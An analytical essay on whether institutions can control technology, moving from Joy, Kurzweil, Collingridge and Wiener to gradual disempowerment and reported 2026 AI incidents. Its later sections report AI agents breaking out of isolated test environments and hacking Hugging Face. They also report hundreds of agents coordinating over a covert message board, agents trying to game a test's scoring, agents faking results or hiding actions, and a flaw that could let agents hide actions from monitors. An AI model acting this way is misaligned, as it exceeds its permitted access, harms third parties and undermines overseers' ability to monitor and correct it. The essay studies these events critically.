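Brown and Duguid expected it to be a long time before robots could really converse, learn or use common sense. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old. They joked that artificial life would threaten nobody until it could enter a debate, join a union or pass a law. They also cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans as zero on a scale from zero to five.

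Computers now converse fluently, learn from examples, write much of the world's new software and can work in groups. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used teams of AI agents to test its defences in 2026, some of the agents found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Robots have improved more slowly.

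Brown and Duguid mocked forecasters for counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every later step would be as easy as the first. They made the opposite mistake by assuming that slow progress would stay slow.

Their argument about institutions doesn't depend on this forecast, because laws can restrict machines and customers can refuse to buy them however capable the machines are. But they had also assumed that society would have decades to prepare, and that software would complement human judgement instead of competing with it. If these assumptions are wrong, institutions have to act faster and control machines that people have stronger reasons to put in charge.

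### Kurzweil, More, Gilder and Vigilante

Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000) he rejected giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, because he feared that a broad ban would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would carry it on. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers would give up only the most dangerous products, such as machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. In one design, a machine could copy itself only by fetching the instructions from a secure central computer, so cutting the connection would stop the copying. Kurzweil also wanted regulators to oversee the work.

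Kurzweil's proposal is more practical than Joy's, because inspectors can check for a specific forbidden product more easily than they can police a whole science. But Kurzweil also wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. Kaczynski had also used the word "suicide" to describe turning the machines off. Both men thought stopping would be disastrous, although they drew opposite conclusions.

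Kurzweil took some comfort from how well computer viruses had been contained. He thought the "immune system" of security software had kept their damage to well under a thousandth of the benefits of computers, though he gave no source for the figure. In 2024, however, security software itself caused the CrowdStrike failure.

Other critics thought that Joy's remedy could not work or would do harm. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More asked how anyone could bind every company, government and hidden group when the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and enforced relinquishment a dystopia. But treaties and political pressure did limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though they did not end it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do.

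In *Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!* (2001), the technology and investment writer George Gilder and Richard Vigilante argued that Joy was offering the political left a new reason for governments to control the economy after the failure of socialism. Joy's warning could still be true even if the left exploited it. But their worry about government control matters when choosing a remedy, because an agency powerful enough to ban whole fields of research everywhere would itself be hard to correct or replace.

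### Collingridge's dilemma

Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes another objection, from the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos. He pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life. By the time the bad effects appear, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause.

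An invented example shows why both acting early and acting late can be poor choices. Suppose ten new technologies will each bring $3 billion in benefits, and one of them will also do $20 billion of damage. Nobody can tell which one until the damage begins, and by then replacing it costs $25 billion. The last row of the table assumes that developers spend $0.5 billion on each technology at the start to keep an alternative available, which reduces the later replacement cost to $6 billion.

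| Choice | Benefits | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all ten at the start | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait, then put up with the damage | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait, then replace the harmful one | $30 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Keep alternatives available, then replace it | $30 billion | $5 billion + $6 billion | $19 billion |

Collingridge recommended something like the last row. Genus and Stirling show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he spent much of his work on ways round his dilemma, although people often cite it as a reason for despair. He advised societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, keep several options open and prefer many small units to a few huge ones. The warning signs are long construction times, large units, heavy investment and a need for special infrastructure. He found these in nuclear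 power, the American space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. Large data centres for AI have most of them too. Small units are often less efficient, however, so a society that follows his advice gives up some efficiency every year for flexibility it may never need.

### How often do institutions catch up?

*Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the dilemma is a real and common difficulty. Based on evidence from the past forty years, it rejects the extreme version, in which nobody would ever control a technology's risks.

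Regulators have done best with new technologies that cause familiar harms. A new engine may burn fuel in an untried way, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do. Even so, governments let millions of dirty cars on to the roads before they began to clean them up. Regulators have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where the risks are hard to calculate but a small number of expert organisations run the equipment and nearly everyone wants strict rules. Risky scientific research is fairly easy to halt as well, because the researchers know one another and depend on public money. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments on combining genes from different species until they had agreed on safety measures.

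Technologies are hardest to control when the harm depends on how people use them, or when one name covers many different things. The article puts artificial intelligence in the second group, since a rule for "AI" may cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

That is a fair description of AI in general use, but training the most advanced models resembles the easier cases. Only a few companies do it, in a limited number of data centres, with staff who understand the work. If the comparison holds, governments should find it easier to control how companies train these models than how millions of people use them afterwards. However, privately funded companies do not depend on public grants as the biologists did.

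### Competition and control by a few

Collingridge thought competition between firms or countries makes a technology harder to change. Once everyone believes one technology is the future, they compete to develop it first and stop looking at alternatives. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions eased this competitive pressure on CFC manufacturers, but governments could impose them only after most large producers had joined.

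Another objection to Brown and Duguid's claim that "society" responds to threats is that society rarely acts as one body. Shoppers had power over genetically modified food because they could refuse to buy it, but job applicants cannot refuse the program an employer uses to sort applications without giving up their chance at the job. If a few executives and officials make the decisions, the result is close to Kaczynski's second outcome, rule by a tiny elite.

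Experts can entrench mistakes. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the 1930s. His findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure, and there were too few independent experts to challenge him. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to decide which groups count. Vetoes can also block useful proposals. If ten groups each have a 90 percent chance of approving a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten approve it is about 35 percent (0.9^10).

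### The training pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, despite the competition between them. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.) Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which makes sense when a pause causes little disruption.

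In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, the company repaired flaws that its own test agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published further weaknesses on 22 October, from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

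Anthropic described a more limited pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but much weaker evidence that society could stop an AI system it depends on. The companies mostly suspended training and internal work, while their customers kept using the models already on sale. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI suffers if a future model arrives late. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when to start again.

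### Promises that companies can change

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, weakened that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

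A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. But the new condition makes the pledge weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's later pause shows that the company may still stop without having promised to, but others cannot count on it doing so.

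Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Such a promise can still do some good, since an auditor may find a problem that managers missed, and a public commitment is embarrassing to break.

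### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union's AI Act sets rules that companies cannot change. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

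A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta did not. Meta must still comply with the Act.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and independent testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. The incidents at the AI companies then became the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning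 OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents and that officials in Brussels hoped for a global agreement.

Asking questions is only the first step in enforcement, and other governments may push back. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They are now due to apply in December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

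The United States also has some binding rules. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Companies still write their own plans, but breaking a promise in one can be an offence. In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill for a federal AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, far less than the largest European fine.

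| Measure | Who can change it | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Fines, orders to make changes, restricted access to the market |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | The company | No penalty attached to the pause itself |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | Criticism, and possibly a penalty under California's law |
| White House accord | The signatories | Criticism |
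| Federal AI Safety Board bill | Congress | Nothing unless it becomes law |

Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the Commission's strongest power, which is to take a model off the European market. Removing a new model would do little harm, because few people would have built their work around it. Removing one that hospitals, banks and software companies had used for five years would harm them as well as its developer, and they would probably lobby against it. The Commission could remove such a model more easily if these customers had already tested a switch to another company's model.

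## Does artificial intelligence change the argument?

Removing an AI model from the hospitals and banks that use it would cause much the same trouble as removing any other software. But most of the machines described so far follow rules a person wrote. The function that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX did what its specification required, and once investigators had identified the rule, engineers could rewrite it.

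Today's AI models have no such list of rules. Engineers choose a training method, and the training sets billions of numbers that together determine how the model responds. When the model does something wrong, there is usually no single line to correct, so the engineers may have to train it again, which can change other behaviour. Many models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, searching for information and sending messages. Someone who gives an agent a task chooses the goal but often doesn't know what steps it will take.

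### Wiener on speed and purpose

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, foresaw these difficulties. Many people of his day dismissed Butler's old warning because they believed that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, replied with the example of a program that played draughts (checkers).

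The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces captured and freedom to move. Each factor has a fixed weight, so an opponent can learn to trick the program. The draughts program also went back over past games and changed the weights to fit the games that players had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, who could no longer predict its moves even though he had chosen the factors.

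The program still played clumsily near the end of a game, and computers played chess only as well as a fair amateur. Some of Wiener's friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. A machine called Belle reached that level in 1983, 23 years later.

Wiener thought people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. He compared people who understand too late to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. In another of his examples, a factory owner sets his machines to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

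Speed also limits how much people can check. Suppose a program makes 60,000 decisions an hour, and a reviewer has time to examine 30, picked at random. She sees one decision in 2,000, so on average the program will make about 2,000 harmful decisions before she comes across one. Ten reviewers would reduce this to about 200. A second program that flagged suspicious decisions could do far better, but only if it flagged the harmful ones.

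Wiener also warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared something similar in war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so engineers would have to use a war game, and the machine might win the game on points while destroying the country it was defending.

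A mistaken goal does less harm in a slow machine, because people can see the results and correct it. Wiener's warnings about speed and mistaken goals therefore matter most together. They also weaken the reassuring part of Kaczynski's forecast, in which machines keep making better decisions than people. A machine can decide well by the measure in its program and still pursue the wrong goal, as the bottle factory did.

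Wiener also believed that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. This claim is less convincing, since a brilliant accountant can follow a client's instructions. But people delegate a task to an intelligent assistant partly because they can't spell out every step, and misunderstandings arise over the steps they leave out.

### How people could lose influence without a revolt

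Wiener was mainly concerned with a machine and its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society as a whole even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

They start by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy, and another is that institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons become much weaker.

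Kaczynski thought people would lose control because they needed machines, while Kulveit and colleagues think it would happen because institutions no longer needed people. Both could happen at once. For example, people living on payments from a highly automated state would depend on it completely and have little to offer in return.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from workers. If half the workers went on strike for a year, it would lose $40 billion, so it has to listen to them. If AI companies paid $90 billion and workers only $10 billion, the same strike would cost the government $5 billion. Workers could still vote, but they would have little else to bargain with.

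Kulveit and colleagues, like Roszak, expect competition to put those who are cautious at a disadvantage. In this case, caution means strict human oversight, so competition could push people out of the economy even if hardly anyone wanted this. The change can also begin before the machines are ready. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need the machines more.

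Governments would have similar reasons to automate, including rivalry with other countries. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do. Automated forces might remove that limit, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it begins. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI adviser to follow them.

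Kulveit and colleagues see a similar limit on harmful ideas. An ideology that destroys the community that believes in it usually dies out because no one is left to spread it. AI systems that write and repeat ideas to one another could keep such an ideology going. The paper's much milder real example is Sydney, a moody, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and a few lines of text could later make unrelated models imitate it.

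People usually expect one institution to correct another, but this can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies can also use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have less and less say in what happens. In the worst one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread AI use leads to lost jobs and then lost livelihoods. No single faulty system causes the harm in this scenario, so repairing individual systems would not prevent it. Governments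 would have to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people can still support themselves.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The hypothesis requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every job. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a related scenario, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such accounts share. If progress stopped halfway, employers would still need people for the remaining work, and those people might become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues themselves include a model in which wages rise at first and collapse only when automation is nearly complete.

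People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. A pensioner whose savings are in company shares has an income and some votes at the annual meeting without working. But share ownership is very unequal, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might find it easier to take their property.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the hypothesis. Governments look after many people whose labour they don't need, and in democracies pensioners often do rather well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners used to work and have children who still do. No society has yet run a democracy in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so experience can't settle the point.

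The closest precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use it to illustrate how a government can become less responsive. The evidence for this effect is mixed. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records going back more than a century and found that oil had not generally made countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found that it had done so since about 1980. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers, at least when people still do most of the work.

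Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies and governments gaining from automation would also gain the power to resist people who noticed their declining influence and tried to stop the process. In a 2025 blog post on reactions to the paper, Kulveit complained that people often shift the hard part of the problem elsewhere, for instance by assuming that obedient AI systems will solve it. That complaint is fair, but a gap in someone's answer doesn't show that disempowerment is likely.

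The paper proposes measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of income that goes to AI instead of workers or investors. It describes labour's share of American income as remarkably stable for over a century, but some official measures show a fall of several percentage points since 2000. Most of that decline came before modern AI. The authors admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. The paper coherently explains how people could lose influence, but there is so far little direct evidence that AI has begun to cause this.

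### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much less dramatic future. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. Their claim that AI is a normal technology is partly a description of AI today, partly a forecast and partly advice on how to treat it.

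*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform society over decades because inventing a method is only the first stage. In his slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing AI models, building products on them, early adoption, and later changes in how everyone works. A language model is an invention, a code editor based on it is a product, and someone who uses the editor to make a simple app is an early adopter. Test results for the model are only weak evidence that the product is useful.

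Hospitals and factories show two reasons why the later stages take time. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners rearranged the whole building around small motors.

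In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the example shows how a technology can have many users and still have little effect on work. Slow adoption gives people time to notice errors and lets them keep alternatives, as Collingridge wanted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A very capable model has little power if it can only advise a doctor who is free to ignore it. People can therefore limit the danger by restricting what a system may do, even if they cannot limit how capable it becomes.

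Engineers already have ways to control AI. They can give a program access only to the files it needs, monitor its behaviour, require approval for risky actions and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. Factory workers once did most of the physical work and now spend much of their time supervising machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many office jobs to change in the same way, so that controlling AI becomes a large part of human work.

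Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about competition. They think that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and the record of self-driving cars partly supports this. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company's owner later gave up the service, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, expanded.

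Both views of competition are probably right about different kinds of mistakes. A robotaxi crash is public, immediate and expensive for the company. If a hiring program unfairly rejects good applicants, they may never find out, and the employer hardly suffers. Companies that keep human oversight gain a competitive advantage in the first case but may be at a disadvantage in the second. Laws therefore matter more where the harm is slow or falls on outsiders.

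In policy, they favour resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also summarises their warning that if AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence will make matters worse. The essay accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology.

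*AI is not normal technology* also objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies or that its effects will stay gradual. This is a good objection to the forecast, but it weakens the practical advice less, because restricted permissions and working fallbacks are useful whichever view is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position. In November 2025 they published a joint article with several forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be dangerous. Kapoor discussed the thesis again in a public conversation in January 2026. The announcement for it, Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), still compared AI with electricity and the internet rather than with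 a runaway superintelligence. Later that year, AI companies provided two difficult tests of their views on adoption and control.

### How much AI research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's six-level scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI.

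| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 3 ("collaborates") | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| 4 ("leads") | AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises |
| 5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people |

By August, Claude had reached level 4 for 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Adoption was far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account would suggest. But an AI company is almost the ideal early adopter because its staff, unlike a hospital's, understand the tool, build it themselves and can usually undo a mistake in code.

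Anthropic did the measurement itself, using records such as staff messages on Slack and having its own models rate the work. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A sharp threshold can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them to level 4.

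Outside checks can also find weaknesses in a developer's own risk assessment. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do by themselves, reviewed a risk report Anthropic issued in February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and overly coarse questions.

METR then carried out a longer investigation inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. These findings support the direction of Anthropic's index, but Anthropic removed some key ones from the public version,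 including the analysis of what might slow progress.

The index measures delegation, but Anthropic's monitoring figures are more relevant to control. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program checked every action before an agent carried it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

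A second program reviews the transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated checks, and people read about 50 of the most serious. Business Today reports that the program flags one or two transcripts per 1,000. At that rate, the weekly total would be 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read about one in every one to two million.

Nobody could supervise that much work by reading it, so the staff's control depends on how well the monitoring programs choose. The published numbers don't show how many harmful actions the programs missed. The staff can still switch the agents off, which would only slow the research. But Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic itself warns that AI-led development could make systems harder for people to understand or control.

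### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models. The agents acted without direction or oversight from OpenAI's staff, who did not know about the break-in for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

OpenAI had given the agents a difficult hacking exercise and relaxed some of the usual safety restrictions. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

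Early reports said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the exercise, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Either way, they pursued success in the exercise by means nobody at OpenAI wanted, much like the machines in Wiener's bottle factory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the problems behind the incident. An agent that can report that a task is impossible has less reason to look for a way round the rules.

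Some agents objected to parts of the attack on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. Good behaviour by most agents may therefore not be enough to prevent an attack. If a harmful step passes from one agent to the next until one accepts it, and each agent independently has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all 700 refuse is less than one in 1,000 (0.99^700).

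OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their isolated test area in late May but let the test continue. Staff closed off that access, and the agents found other ways out. In early July the agents' messages overloaded a shared service, which staff rebuilt without realising what the messages meant. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they had correct information but misunderstood it.

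Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew the source. Its engineers had trouble investigating because commercial AI tools would not process the attackers' code, which looked malicious. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company turned to GLM 5.2, a freely available model that it could run on its own computers. The model reviewed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and helped contain the breach. OpenAI later contacted Hugging Face to take responsibility.

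The agents were outside OpenAI's control for a time, but this was not loss of control in the full sense, because people could still stop them. They could do so without serious disruption because no customer relied on the agents. The investigation was less reassuring, since people needed AI to read what other AI had done. The agents' own explanations often swayed METR's AI tools. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

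Some security researchers blamed human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated the test environment properly. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. They have a point, because ordinary security measures might have prevented the attack. But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI admits that it first treated the episode mainly as a security problem and later recognised that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

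There were also earlier cases. In May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions, and in some they faked results or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks the agents completed properly.

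Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that OpenAI had neglected the ordinary precautions they recommend, and that better engineering was the remedy. But their argument also assumes that companies can find a system's faults in harmless settings before giving it power, and OpenAI's test itself harmed another company. The public account is incomplete because OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days.

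### What experts disagree about

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, five months before the attack. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this, although they were getting better at relevant ones, such as working independently. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a model might behave well in a test and differently in use.

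Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Anyone making a forecast has to guess how capable AI will become, whether it will act against people's wishes, and whether people will put it where it can do serious damage. Two experts who agree about today's systems can therefore reach very different conclusions.

The attack on Hugging Face is mostly relevant to the second of these guesses. It is strong evidence that capable agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, but not that they want power for its own sake. People regained control within days, so the report's cautious judgement about existing systems still held, though by a smaller margin than seemed likely in February.

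### Which steps does AI strengthen?

AI supports the early steps of Kaczynski's argument more than the later ones. Anthropic's index shows how quickly people delegate work when a machine does it well, and 1,200 communicating agents add a kind of complexity their designers did not plan. But Wiener's bottle factory is a reason to doubt that delegation is always reasonable. A machine can look better than people for months because it does well on the wrong measure.

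Evidence is mixed on whether people become unable to make the decisions themselves. At Anthropic and Hugging Face, the main obstacle was how much material there was and how quickly it appeared. An expert who reads one of the 50 transcripts may understand it fully. Full automation of AI research would be a more serious problem, because people might then be unable to follow how the next model was developed. Anthropic has said that full automation, which has not happened yet, could increase the risk of losing control.

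The least proven step in the argument is still the claim that it would be very hard to stop using the machines. OpenAI's agents were easy to do without, and Hugging Face replaced one AI tool with another during an emergency. General-purpose models may even be easier to replace than older software, since many of them can work from the same written instructions. That advantage would disappear if the substitutes shared a fault, or if an organisation had dismissed the people who could check the new model's work.

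AI also revives Joy's worry about things that spread by copying. Perrigo reports that freely downloadable models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the most advanced private ones. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot recall the copies, so society could lose control of a dangerous model without depending on it. Yet the model that helped Hugging Face contain the attack was also free to download, so a ban on such models would remove a useful fallback.

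AI most changes the last step of the argument, which is that machines end up in control. OpenAI's agents may not have had aims in any deep sense, but they looked for new ways out after staff closed the old ones. People trying to correct such a system may have to overcome its attempts to get round them, as well as expense and ignorance. This is still far from machines running a society. Supporting Kaczynski's conclusion would require evidence that hospitals, banks or governments had tried to do without their AI systems and failed.
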